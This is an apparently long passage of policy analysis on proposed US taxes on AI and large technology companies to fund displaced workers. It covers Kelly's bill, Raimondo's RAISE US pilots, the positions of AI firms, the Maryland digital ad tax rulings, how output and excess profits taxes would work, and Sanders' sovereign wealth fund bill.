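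Raimondo argues that few governors try anything new because they will take the blame if they spend public money on an untried program and it fails. Private donors, she says, can pay for the first trial and absorb the loss if it goes badly. If the program works, a governor or legislature can put public money into it with much less risk. When her interviewer suggested that government would ultimately have to provide the money, she replied, "That's our theory of the case."

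Raimondo therefore sees private gifts as a way to prepare for public spending, which makes her endorsement of a federal bill less surprising. But Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*, quoted her as having little hope for "bold action by Congress in the next few years". She wanted states to have tested programs ready for Congress to copy when it did act.

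Gifts have the advantage of speed. RAISE US was setting up programs in four states before Kelly introduced his bill. But its $735 million in commitments is small, about one-fortieth of the bill's $30 billion advance. At the bill's replacement rate, $735 million would cover 26 weeks of benefits for about 31,000 people who had earned $1,200 a week. Boak cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, and the money divided among that many people would come to about $29 each.

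These figures show that gifts of this size couldn't replace a public program if the worst forecasts came true. They aren't a criticism of RAISE US's pilots, because the group doesn't plan to pay benefits on that scale.

Relying on gifts also rewards companies that don't give. Suppose every $100 million spent on displaced workers is worth $30 million to each of ten large companies, because people keep buying their products and politics stays calmer. A company that gave $100 million on its own would lose $70 million, while the other nine would gain $30 million each. If all ten gave $100 million, each would come out $200 million ahead, but a company that let the other nine pay would come out $270 million ahead.

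Raimondo recognized this as a "collective action problem" and said she was trying to solve it by bringing companies together. A coalition can use persuasion and public pressure, but any member can leave, whereas a tax makes everyone above the threshold pay. Anthropic, one of her donors, has made a similar point about employers that could retrain workers instead of dismissing them. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "voluntary action isn't a substitute for a government response".

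There is some reason to doubt that voluntary retraining works. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* noted that companies such as Amazon had spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up warehouse automation. It also cited a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programs, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. That finding casts as much doubt on Kelly's training funding as on Raimondo's.

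It is also a good argument for her pilots. If a new kind of training doesn't work, it is much better to find out in Arkansas for a few million dollars than across the country for a few billion. Unemployment benefits don't need the same testing, because governments already know that they replace part of people's lost income. No donor could afford to pay them nationally, so it makes most sense to fund them with taxes and use gifts to test training programs.

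### Raimondo's ideas on wages and layoffs

Raimondo had published her own proposals before she endorsed Kelly's. In a March 2026 *New York Times* opinion article, which DT Next reprinted, she argued that a mid-career accountant who loses a job to AI may need a four-month credential and temporary wage insurance more than another master's degree. Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job.

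Raimondo's wage insurance idea would fix a weakness in Kelly's bill, which could pay some unemployed workers more than the jobs they can find. Under the bill, a worker who had earned $1,200 a week would receive $900 a week while unemployed. If the only job available paid $800, taking it would cut the worker's income by $100 a week for as long as the benefits would have lasted. If wage insurance covered, for example, half of the $400 difference between the old and new wages, the worker would have $1,000 a week in the new job and a reason to take it.

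Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites American research in which wage insurance got more people back to work and paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax receipts. Studies in Canada and Germany found weaker results. RAISE US plans to test wage insurance with academic researchers, and the pilots could help explain the difference.

Raimondo has also criticized the unemployment system that Kelly wants to make more generous. She told Masters of Scale that it replaces only a tiny part of the income of people earning more than about $80,000, and that they lose their benefits if they start a business or go back to school. Kelly's 75 percent guarantee would address the first complaint. The published descriptions of his bill don't indicate whether it would address the others.

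Her ideas about corporate taxes differ more from Kelly's. In the *Times* she proposed tax credits for on-the-job training and suggested states try tax reforms that reward companies for keeping workers and penalize them for layoffs. In a TED talk that Nawaz and Merchant excerpted for PBS, she called for a system in which it is "more expensive to abandon workers than to retrain them".

A penalty of that kind would fall on any employer that cut jobs, including the insurance company that replaced its claims clerks, which would owe nothing under Kelly's bill. This fits Raimondo's view that all companies, not only technology companies, have a responsibility to workers. The penalty would also give the insurer a reason to keep the clerks, while a tax on its AI supplier would do so only if the supplier raised its prices.

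Tax credits for retaining workers would cost a state money that it would have to find elsewhere, and some of that money would go to employers who would have kept their workers anyway. Anthropic warned that retention credits can keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud. Penalties for layoffs raise money, but they could make companies more reluctant to hire.

Raimondo's promise to stay out of the national tax debate evidently didn't cover experiments in the states, since Boak reported that RAISE US was exploring changes to corporate taxes. Her published proposals don't include a tax on AI output, advertising revenue or excess profits, and her endorsement doesn't suggest that she has added one.

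### Jon Shirley and Jason Goldman

Two endorsers with careers in technology were much clearer than Raimondo about who should pay. Jon Shirley, a former president, chief operating officer and director of Microsoft, said the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". He praised the bill for putting "industry dollars" into supporting workers whose jobs are changing.

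Jason Goldman built internet platforms early in his career and later became the White House's chief digital officer. He said he had watched policy arrive "years after the consequences did" and didn't want that to happen again with AI. He liked that the industry would fund the bill, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone".

Neither Shirley nor Goldman speaks for a company that would owe the taxes. Shirley stepped down as Microsoft's president in 1990, so his support doesn't indicate Microsoft's position. Their experience gives some weight to their view of how technology companies behave, and Goldman's point about late regulation comes from having worked on the products. But they have no special knowledge of how the taxes would work, and like most of the other endorsers, they didn't discuss the AI-usage tax or the other two.

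### What the AI companies have said about taxes

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon appear to have made no public statement on Kelly's bill. Their silence could mean many things, since a company has little reason to attack a bill with no cosponsors, and large companies often leave such fights to their trade associations.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both discussed taxes on AI earlier in 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that the extreme inequality AI might cause would "justify a more robust tax policy". He added that billionaires had a practical reason to support a good version of such a policy, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He hasn't said whether he considers Kelly's bill a good or bad version.

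Amodei was more specific in June. He suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*. Raimondo, whose organization Anthropic helps fund, opposes a basic income and says a job provides dignity and purpose as well as pay.

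Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework at the same time, with different proposals for each of three levels of unemployment. The table lists them beside the closest provisions in Kelly's bill.

| Unemployment rate | What Anthropic proposed | Nearest provision in Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping workers, investment accounts for more Americans | Training programs |
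| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out | Benefits of at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks |
| Unprecedented | New tax revenue, perhaps for a basic income or a public wealth fund | Three taxes on the largest technology companies |

Anthropic and Kelly differ mainly on when new taxes should begin. Anthropic linked them to a level of unemployment the country has never seen, and the rate was 4.3 percent when it published its proposals. Kelly would introduce the taxes and the higher benefits together, whatever the unemployment rate. Anthropic said it was willing to help fund the responses it recommended, and pledged $350 million for research and fellowships, but it didn't say it would accept a tax at today's unemployment rate. Its published views are consistent with either supporting or opposing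 Kelly's bill.

An earlier Anthropic list of policy ideas included taxes on automation to offset the harm to displaced workers. The company cautioned that the ideas weren't necessarily its own positions, so the list shouldn't count as support for a tax like Kelly's.

OpenAI set out its ideas in a 13-page paper in April. Fortune (2026) quoted its suggestions for raising more revenue from capital, including higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI also suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor". The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, initially funded in part by AI companies, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription.

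A tax on sustained returns from AI would resemble Kelly's excess profits tax. A tax on automated labor could come closer to his AI-usage tax, but it might apply only when a system replaces a worker, such as a clerk, while Kelly's would also apply when a chatbot helps a student with homework. OpenAI has therefore supported the general idea of taxing AI's gains without committing to the AI-usage tax, which would affect it most.

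Altman has also become less worried about the problem the taxes are meant to address. Roll Call reported that in late May he said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. A month later he welcomed the OpenAI Foundation's support for RAISE US, saying helping people through AI's economic effects was one of the most important things to start thinking about.

Executives at Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also praised RAISE US, without indicating their views on taxes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "a broad partnership", Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, emphasized skills, and Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet and Google, spoke of combining the strengths of the public and private sectors. A company could donate to a training organization whether it accepts a tax or hopes to avoid one.

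Meta isn't among the named donors to RAISE US. Axios reported that Meta was putting $115 million into its own program, which trains people for construction and other data center work and guarantees them a job at the end. Meta's advertising revenue was about $160 billion in 2024. Even a 1 percent tax on that revenue, with no threshold, would cost the company $1.6 billion a year, about 14 times its training pledge.

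## The case against the technology taxes

Critics have published very little about the Make AI Work for Americans Act itself. NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, three trade associations for large technology companies, appear to have made no public statement on it. Most of the case against the taxes comes from objections to Kelly's 2025 roadmap or to AI taxes in general.

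The exception is the tax columnist Leahey, who called some of the bill's choices odd. On 6 October 2026 he linked to a Bloomberg Tax commentary with a headline about the bill's struggle to connect technology with economic harms. His complaint is about what the AI-usage tax would measure, not whether technology companies should pay more.

### Objections from before the bill

The Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, opposed Kelly's fund when it was still an idea in the roadmap. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu compared excise taxes on AI (taxes on a particular product or activity) to a tax to slow down railroads in the 19th century or inventory software in the 1980s. He argued that countries slow to adopt new technology fall behind, and cited Federal Reserve research that attributes part of Europe's lag behind the United States since 2000 to weaker investment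 in new technology.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made a similar argument to Roll Call in June 2026. If the country taxes AI, he said, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", by which he meant China. Another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, told the same reporter that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". Both senators spoke before Kelly's bill existed. Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an April editorial, also opposed new taxes meant to slow the displacement of workers, though it accepted that the disruption would be serious.

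Kelly wants the taxes to raise money, not to slow AI down, but a tax can discourage an activity even when its sponsor doesn't intend it to. This objection applies most to the AI-usage tax, which would make each use of an AI system more expensive to supply. It hardly applies to the digital advertising tax, because a company wouldn't owe less by delaying its AI products.

A related objection is that the tax code should treat industries alike. Leddy, reporting for Thomson Reuters on experts' reactions to various AI tax proposals, found that experts across the political spectrum raised this principle, called neutrality. Economists usually make an exception for activities that harm people who have no say in them, such as pollution. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, start from the premise that AI can cause such harm through environmental pressure on local communities,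 the displacement of workers and artists, and wider risks from rapid development. But such a tax works well only if it falls on the harmful activity, and Kelly's taxes are only loosely tied to the activities that cause these harms.

The Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* makes a milder case against the roadmap. The libertarian think tank called Kelly's fund "targeted redistribution", because AI companies already pay ordinary taxes and the fund would single out earnings from one kind of innovation. It warned that a large tax spent on programs "of dubious value" would leave companies less to reinvest. It also thought heavy regulation could stifle startups, and didn't say which danger was greater. Much of its other criticism concerned federal money for power and water systems, which the bill seems to have dropped.

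The Reason Foundation also mentioned a precedent that helps Kelly. Telephone companies must pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and broadband service in rural and underserved areas. Most of them recover the money from their customers, often as a separate line on the bill. Congress can therefore make one industry pay for a public purpose, but the industry may not bear the cost. Who does bear it (the tax incidence) probably differs for each of Kelly's three taxes.

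### The digital advertising tax

Opponents of advertising taxes say that platforms will pass them on to advertisers, who will pass them on to shoppers. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax Is Overturned* (2026) makes this argument about state taxes. Some evidence for it comes from Britain, which introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2020. That November, Google began adding 2 percent to its bills for ads shown there.

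A surcharge doesn't determine who bears the tax, however, because Google and Meta sell most of their ads by auction. Suppose a shoe store will pay up to $1 for a click on its ad. If the platform adds a 5 percent surcharge, an attentive store will lower its bid to about 95 cents to keep its total cost at $1. Its rivals will do the same, so advertisers pay what they paid before and the platform keeps less.

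A platform also has little reason to raise its ad prices in response to the tax. Showing one more ad costs it almost nothing, so the price that brings in the most revenue also brings in the most profit. A 5 percent tax on revenue leaves the platform with 95 percent of its revenue at any price, so the most profitable price stays the same. Smaller competitors below the bill's threshold would owe nothing, which would make it even harder for large platforms to raise prices.

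This argument has limits. Platforms set minimum bids and could raise them. Many small businesses don't adjust their bids carefully, and some have no good alternative to Google or Instagram. Negotiated ad prices, such as those on streaming services, may respond differently to the tax than auction prices. The platforms would probably bear much of the tax and advertisers some of it, but nobody has measured the shares for a tax like Kelly's.

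#### Maryland's tax

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. It applied to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, *Ad Infinitum*, 2026). The rate ranged from 2.5 percent to 10 percent of a company's advertising revenue in Maryland, increasing with its worldwide revenue. If two companies each sold $10 million of ads in the state, one with $200 million in worldwide revenue would owe $250,000, and one with $15 billion would owe $1 million.

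The companies fought the tax from the start. A trial court struck it down, but Maryland's Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2023 because the companies hadn't first asked the tax authorities for refunds, according to CalTax (2026), a California taxpayers' association. Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock then asked for refunds, and the state refused. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled for all three. The refunds, with interest, were for 2022, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). The state had 30 days to appeal, and tax lawyers expected it to.

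Most of the decision's legal reasoning wouldn't apply to a federal tax, though Kelly's opponents may cite it. The court relied partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 law that forbids states and local governments, but not Congress, to tax online commerce while leaving similar offline commerce untaxed. The court also held that Maryland had taxed more than its fair share of interstate business and had reached beyond its borders by tying the rate to worldwide revenue. The rules it applied keep one state from taxing what companies do in another, but Congress can tax American companies on income from anywhere.

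A federal tax limited to the largest sellers of advertising would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Maryland exempted companies that mainly provide news without defining "news", and in Peacock's case the court found this unconstitutional because officials would have to judge a company's content. Published accounts of Kelly's bill don't mention a news exemption. Even without one, a platform might invoke a 1936 Supreme Court decision against Louisiana, which had taxed advertising only in newspapers with a circulation above 20,000. But a court could well see a difference between newspapers and Google.

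The court's factual findings are more awkward for Kelly. The judges found digital and non-digital advertising nearly identical, rejecting Maryland's argument that digital advertising is a different product because it is more targeted and relies on more data. This finding supports the complaint about neutrality. If a television ad and a YouTube ad do the same job for a car dealer, it is hard to explain why Congress should tax only one. Kelly's supporters could reply that the largest platforms earn far more from advertising than broadcasters do, but that is an argument for taxing large profits, and the bill has a separate tax for those.

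Maryland also let companies pass the tax on to customers but barred them from showing it on the bill, according to Accounting Today's *Court strikes down ban on disclosing Maryland digital ad tax*. A federal appeals court found that the ban violated the First Amendment, and Judge Julius Richardson wrote that "complaining about taxes remains a grand American political tradition". Koklanaris (2025) reported in *Md. May Not Enforce Pass-Through Provision In Digital Ad Tax* that by October 2025 a court had permanently barred the state from enforcing the rule. Congress would face the same First Amendment problem if it tried to stop companies from disclosing Kelly's tax to advertisers.

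Maryland's tax raised about $535.5 million through July 2026, according to the tax software company Avalara (2026), but the state has spent none of it because of the lawsuits. Maryland has a little under 2 percent of the country's population, so a national tax with the same rates might raise very roughly $6 billion to $7 billion a year. That would cover the AI Horizon Fund's $15,600 top-up for about 400,000 unemployed workers, with nothing left for training or for repaying the Treasury.

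Three other states, Utah, Washington and Illinois, passed similar laws in the year before the ruling, and Utah and Washington already face lawsuits, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Kelly's tax would apply on top of any state taxes that survive in court.

### The AI-usage tax

The AI-usage tax is the most likely to be passed on to customers. An advertising platform can absorb a tax on revenue because each extra ad costs it so little. An AI company pays for chips and electricity each time someone uses its models, and a tax on each unit of output adds to that cost. Competition also holds down its prices. If several large companies sell similar models for little more than they cost to run, all of them will have to charge more or lose money on every sale.

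Instead of raising the price of a monthly subscription, the company could lower subscribers' usage limits or give them shorter answers. It might show more ads to people who use its chatbot for free. These changes would place part of the tax on users but would be harder to notice than a surcharge.

Taxing the AI that businesses use raises a different problem. In an analysis published by Brookings (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favor distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce something else. They don't oppose taxes on AI, and Muresianu criticized them for supporting taxes on tokens and robots. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, but the company had no say in the analysis.

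A tax on business inputs can build up along a supply chain. If a software company uses AI to write a program, a law firm uses the program and more AI to draft a contract, and a builder pays the law firm, the price of a house may include the same tax several times. Companies would also have a reason to choose a slower, untaxed method. Most countries' value-added taxes avoid this by giving businesses credit for the tax they have paid on their purchases. Descriptions of Kelly's tax don't mention such a credit.

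#### Measuring output

One advantage of the bill's 10-kilobyte unit over the token, the usual unit of sale, is that a byte is the same size everywhere. Each company decides how its models divide text into tokens, so the same paragraph may contain 100 tokens for one model and 130 for another. A tax per token would reward a company for using longer tokens.

The number of bytes an AI system produces has little to do with the harm the tax is supposed to pay for, which is presumably the point of Leahey's commentary. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides a million claims and returns only the word "approve" or "reject" for each. Its finished output is about seven million bytes, or 700 taxable units. A two-megabyte picture is 200 units, so the tax on the system's output would equal the tax on three and a half pictures, even though the system could replace a whole department of claims clerks.

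The result would change if the law counted the reasoning text a model generates before its answer, which can be many times longer than the answer. Counting it would make the tax track the amount of computing more closely, but would also penalize companies for letting their models do longer reasoning. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat compression. A computer can often shrink ordinary text to a third of its size before sending it, and the tax shouldn't depend on whether a company does so.

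Some output would escape the tax altogether. Developers release open-weight models for anyone to download and run on their own machines. If the tax applied only to the largest technology companies, a bank could avoid it by running one of these models itself, and many of the best are Chinese. This lends some support to Rounds's warning that a taxed activity "goes elsewhere". The location of the servers would matter less under a well-written law, because a tax on output delivered to American customers would apply wherever a company generated it.

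#### When prices fall

A tax fixed in cents per unit becomes a larger percentage of the price as the product gets cheaper, and AI prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later it charged 60 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that did about as well on many tests. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have added less than 1 percent to the first price and 83 percent to the second.

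The table shows the same effect in an invented example. The tax is again 50 cents per million tokens, close to what a company would owe at a tenth of a cent per 10-kilobyte unit. The last column shows the tax on usage that costs $1 million before tax.

| Price per million tokens | Tax per million tokens | Tax as a share of the price | Tax on $1 million of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | 5 percent | $50,000 |
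| $1 | $0.50 | 50 percent | $500,000 |
| $0.10 | $0.50 | 500 percent | $5 million |

A tax rate that seemed modest when Congress passed it could make AI several times more expensive within a few years. The federal gasoline tax has had the opposite problem, because inflation has reduced its value since Congress last raised it in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon.

A fixed tax would also burden buyers unevenly at any one time. Companies charge many times more for their best models than for their simplest ones, so the tax would double the cost for a small business that relies on the cheapest models but barely affect a bank that buys the best.

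Kelly's supporters have a partial answer. People usually use more AI when it gets cheaper, so a tax on quantity could raise more money just as AI spreads through the economy and more workers need help. Congress could keep the rate from becoming excessive by lowering it automatically as prices fall. It could also tax a percentage of what customers pay, which would avoid both the problem and the need to count bytes. Ramzanali's Vanderbilt paper, which is generally sympathetic to taxing AI, lists a tax on AI revenue separately from a tax on tokens. A percentage tax would miss free services, and companies that bundle AI with other products would have to decide how much of the price to attribute to it. Those difficulties seem smaller than the risk that falling prices could unintentionally raise the effective tax rate a hundredfold.

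### The excess profits tax

In principle, an excess profits tax is the hardest of the three to pass on. A company already charging its most profitable price can't gain by changing it when the government takes a quarter of the excess, so its shareholders receive less. Even Muresianu, who objects to singling out AI, sees merit in a tax on "supernormal" profits. He suggested that Congress could turn the corporate income tax into one by letting every company deduct its labor and investment costs in full.

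The result depends on how the law defines a normal profit. In a hypothetical example, a company's annual profit rises from $50 billion to $80 billion, and a 25 percent tax applies to the excess.

| How the law defines the excess | Excess profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profit above the earlier level of $50 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Profit above a 10 percent return on $400 billion of capital | $40 billion | $10 billion |
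| Profit above a 10 percent return on $700 billion of capital, after heavy spending on data centers | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Only the part of the increase that came from AI, here $12 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion |

The company makes the same profit in every row, but the highest tax is four times the lowest. Each definition is also unfair in its own way. Comparing profits with an earlier period favors companies that were already very profitable. A company that earned $80 billion in both periods would owe nothing, while a startup whose profits rose from zero to $5 billion would owe tax on all of it. Comparing profits with capital favors companies that own expensive buildings and machines over those whose main assets are software and skilled employees. During the Second World War, Congress let companies choose whichever method suited them, which reduced complaints but lost some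 revenue.

Companies can also avoid tax by shifting profits. Suppose the invented company transfers the rights to its AI software to a subsidiary in Ireland, which then charges the American parent $10 billion a year to use it. The parent's profit falls to $70 billion, and under the first definition its tax falls from $7.5 billion to $5 billion, although nothing about the business has changed. A law that taxed only profits from AI would be even easier to avoid, because a company could lower its taxable profit without moving anything abroad, just by assigning more of its shared costs to the AI division.

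The usual remedy is to tax a company's entire worldwide profit, starting with the figure it reports to shareholders. Executives who want a high share price have little reason to understate that figure. Congress took this approach in 2022 with its 15 percent minimum tax on very large corporations, though it allowed generous deductions for investment. The method would work less well if Kelly's tax covered only AI profits, since companies don't have to report those separately.

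#### The 1980 tax on oil

Opponents of excess profits taxes often mention the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, which Congress passed in 1980 as it removed price controls on oil. Despite its name, it taxed part of the sale price of oil rather than profits. The government set a base price for each type of oil and took a share of anything above it, up to 70 percent for oil from older wells. At that rate, if the base price was $15 and a barrel sold for $35, the tax on the $20 difference was $14.

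The government had expected the tax to raise $393 billion over the decade. According to the Congressional Research Service, it raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988, and the shortfall was mainly due to falling oil prices. The service also estimated that the tax reduced American oil production by 1 to 8 percent and increased imports. The world market set the price and foreign oil was exempt, so American producers couldn't pass the tax on to buyers, and some produced less.

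Kelly's excess profits tax wouldn't necessarily repeat that failure. A tax on a company's total profit above a normal return doesn't make any particular sale unprofitable, whereas the oil tax could make an aging well unprofitable to run. The AI-usage tax is more like the oil tax because it would also apply to each unit sold and might also exempt some competitors.

The lesson about revenue applies more directly, because windfall taxes raise money only as long as the windfall lasts, and AI profits could disappoint investors as badly as oil prices did. If they did, the AI Horizon Fund would still owe the Treasury its $30 billion advance and would have promised benefits to unemployed workers. Technology profits might also fall during a recession, when the fund would need the most money.

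### The missing AI profits

In the roadmap, Sen. Mark Kelly's office called it "common sense to tap the enormous profits" of large companies that develop and deploy AI. The Arizona columnist Robb replied in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI* that the developers had no profits. He noted that OpenAI didn't expect to make a profit until near the end of the decade, and that competition might prevent any developer from earning unusually high profits. Robb was writing about the roadmap, but his point about losses still held when Ramzanali wrote in October 2026.

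Robb also argued that Kelly would "rob these companies of internally generated investment capital" and so help China. A company that loses money has no internally generated capital to take. If it later became very profitable, the excess profits tax would leave it less to reinvest, though by then it should also be able to raise money from investors more easily. Robb's argument is stronger against the AI-usage tax, which doesn't depend on profits.

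For now, the excess profits tax would fall mainly on companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, if it applied to them at all. Much of their profit comes from older businesses, such as search advertising and office software. Alphabet could owe all three taxes. Its search ads could be taxed twice, through the advertising tax and the excess profits tax, unless the bill lets companies deduct one from the other. A critic could therefore see AI as an excuse to tax successful technology companies.

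OpenAI and Anthropic lose money partly because they spend so much on computing, and much of that spending goes to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. Some of the developers' losses are their suppliers' profits, so a tax on the suppliers would still reach money that AI has already generated.

Even if AI developers later become highly profitable, they may not pay much tax at first. Under the ordinary corporate income tax, a company can use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in later years. If Kelly's excess profits tax allowed the same deduction, a developer that had lost $50 billion could earn large profits for several years before it owed much.

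#### Whether AI is undertaxed

Muresianu and Robb argue that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits, so companies that earn more will pay more. Ramzanali disputes this, reporting that federal tax breaks in 2025 saved Microsoft $18.7 billion, Alphabet $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion, Meta $13.7 billion and Nvidia $6.8 billion. States and cities also give data centers sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions. He adds that the industry grew out of decades of government-funded research, and concludes that AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has paid in tax.

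The federal figures partly reflect taxes that are delayed rather than permanently avoided. An important tax break lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment such as servers in the year it buys them, instead of over several years, so it pays less tax now and more later. A company that is rapidly building data centers will therefore have an unusually low tax rate until construction slows. The Tax Foundation regards an immediate deduction as the correct treatment of investment. In an analysis of two other senators' plans to deny the deduction to certain data centers, the Tax Foundation (2026) warned of arbitrary lines between companies and of investment moving overseas.

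Ramzanali also argues that AI threatens the government's other income. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. If AI moves income from wages to profits, which the law taxes more lightly, the economy could grow while tax revenue shrinks. Muresianu expects revenue to rise, because a more productive economy has more income to tax and workers' share of national income has stayed near 70 percent since 1940. His reading of the past is fair, but it doesn't address Ramzanali's concern about what happens if that share falls.

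They also disagree about whether the tax code favors machines over people. Muresianu says it doesn't, because companies can deduct wages in full and have often had to wait years to deduct the cost of equipment. But he leaves out payroll taxes. An employer who pays a worker $100,000 also owes $7,650 for Social Security and Medicare, and the worker owes the same amount, while neither tax applies to $100,000 spent on servers or AI services. Now that companies can deduct the cost of most equipment immediately, the payroll tax gives them a modest reason to prefer machines.

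Ramzanali makes a good case that large technology companies could pay more, but his argument doesn't specifically support Kelly's three taxes. He offers 34 options and recommends none of them over the others. Several, such as a higher corporate income tax or an end to tax breaks for data centers, would raise money from the same companies without requiring anyone to define AI or count its output. ITEP, the research group that calculated the companies' tax rates, distinguishes between taxes meant to share the gains from AI more fairly and taxes meant to address its specific harms. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing among taxes before deciding what they want a tax to do. They were responding to another senator's proposal, but the criticism also applies to Kelly's bill. A broad tax on high profits would work best if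 Kelly mainly wants those who gain most from AI to contribute, and none of his taxes is well suited to discouraging employers from replacing people.

### Finding out who would pay

Illinois and Utah may soon provide much better evidence on who bears a tax on advertising. Megally and colleagues report that Illinois will tax targeted advertising at 10 percent and Utah at 4.7 percent, both from 1 January 2027. If the courts let the taxes take effect, economists could compare what advertisers pay, including any surcharge, to reach people in those states and in neighboring ones before and after that date. If the total price in Illinois rose by 10 percent relative to Indiana, advertisers would be bearing nearly all of the tax, but if it didn't change, the platforms would be. Finding out whether shoppers also pay more would be much harder, since advertising is only a small part of the price of most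 products.

The most useful way to study the AI-usage tax would be to compare companies just above the bill's threshold with those just below it. Researchers would need to track prices, usage limits and the length of answers, because a company could pass on the tax through any of them. They would also need to track how many customers switched to smaller suppliers or to models they could run themselves. Until a government taxes AI output, the best substitute is to study how AI companies adjust their prices when computing costs change.

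Share prices would give the earliest evidence of who would bear the excess profits tax, because wages and investment would take years to respond. If Congress unexpectedly moved toward passing the tax and the affected companies lost about as much market value as it was likely to cost them, that would suggest investors expected shareholders to bear it. A smaller fall could mean that investors expected customers or employees to bear part of the tax, or the companies to avoid it. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers eventually bear about a quarter of the ordinary corporate income tax, because it reduces investment, which makes workers less productive. Workers should bear a smaller share of a tax limited to excess profits, but only if Congress sets the normal return high enough to avoid discouraging ordinary investment.

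## Rival plans in Congress and the dispute over when to act

Many lawmakers agree with Kelly that AI could put a lot of people out of work, but several had written their own bills before he introduced his. In June, Brookings (2026) called the federal proposals "a soup, not a plan" and attributed them to public anxiety and election-year competition. Blake reported that nearly 80 percent of Americans in an October AP-NORC poll said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important.

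The rival sponsors disagree with Kelly about which companies should pay, how they should pay, and whether workers need money, training or a public job. They also disagree about whether spending should start before AI's effects appear in unemployment figures.

### Sanders: half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies in stock instead of money. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. A company with 100 million shares would give the fund another 100 million, and a founder who owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent.

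News reports often describe the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also covers AI data centers, the chips inside them and advanced robots, so it should reach Nvidia and the AI operations of Alphabet and Microsoft. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of it.

Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the tax as a one-time payment, but under the bill's text a company would owe the fund another share for every share it later issued to investors or employees. This would matter little to an established company that rarely sells stock, but a developer that loses money and sells shares to pay for computing would have to give the fund a share for each one it sold.

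Sanders argues that AI gets its value from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, so the public should own part of the result. Kelly said something similar in his Senate speech, but Sanders also wants the public to have some control over the companies. The president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. Sanders told reporters that the representatives could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The published accounts of Kelly's bill describe no comparable power over how companies use AI.

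Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value on payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing. With $7 trillion in the fund, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country, which matches Sanders's estimate of the first payments.

The fund would probably struggle to raise that money. It couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects to use dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, and unprofitable companies seldom pay dividends.

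Sanders was still the bill's only sponsor in August, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and the bill was with the Senate Finance Committee. The idea of public ownership has wider appeal than the bill. President Trump has also proposed taking government stakes in AI companies, and Fortune (2026) noted that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders said he hadn't discussed his plan with the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over half the company.

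### Casar: a tax that pays for public jobs

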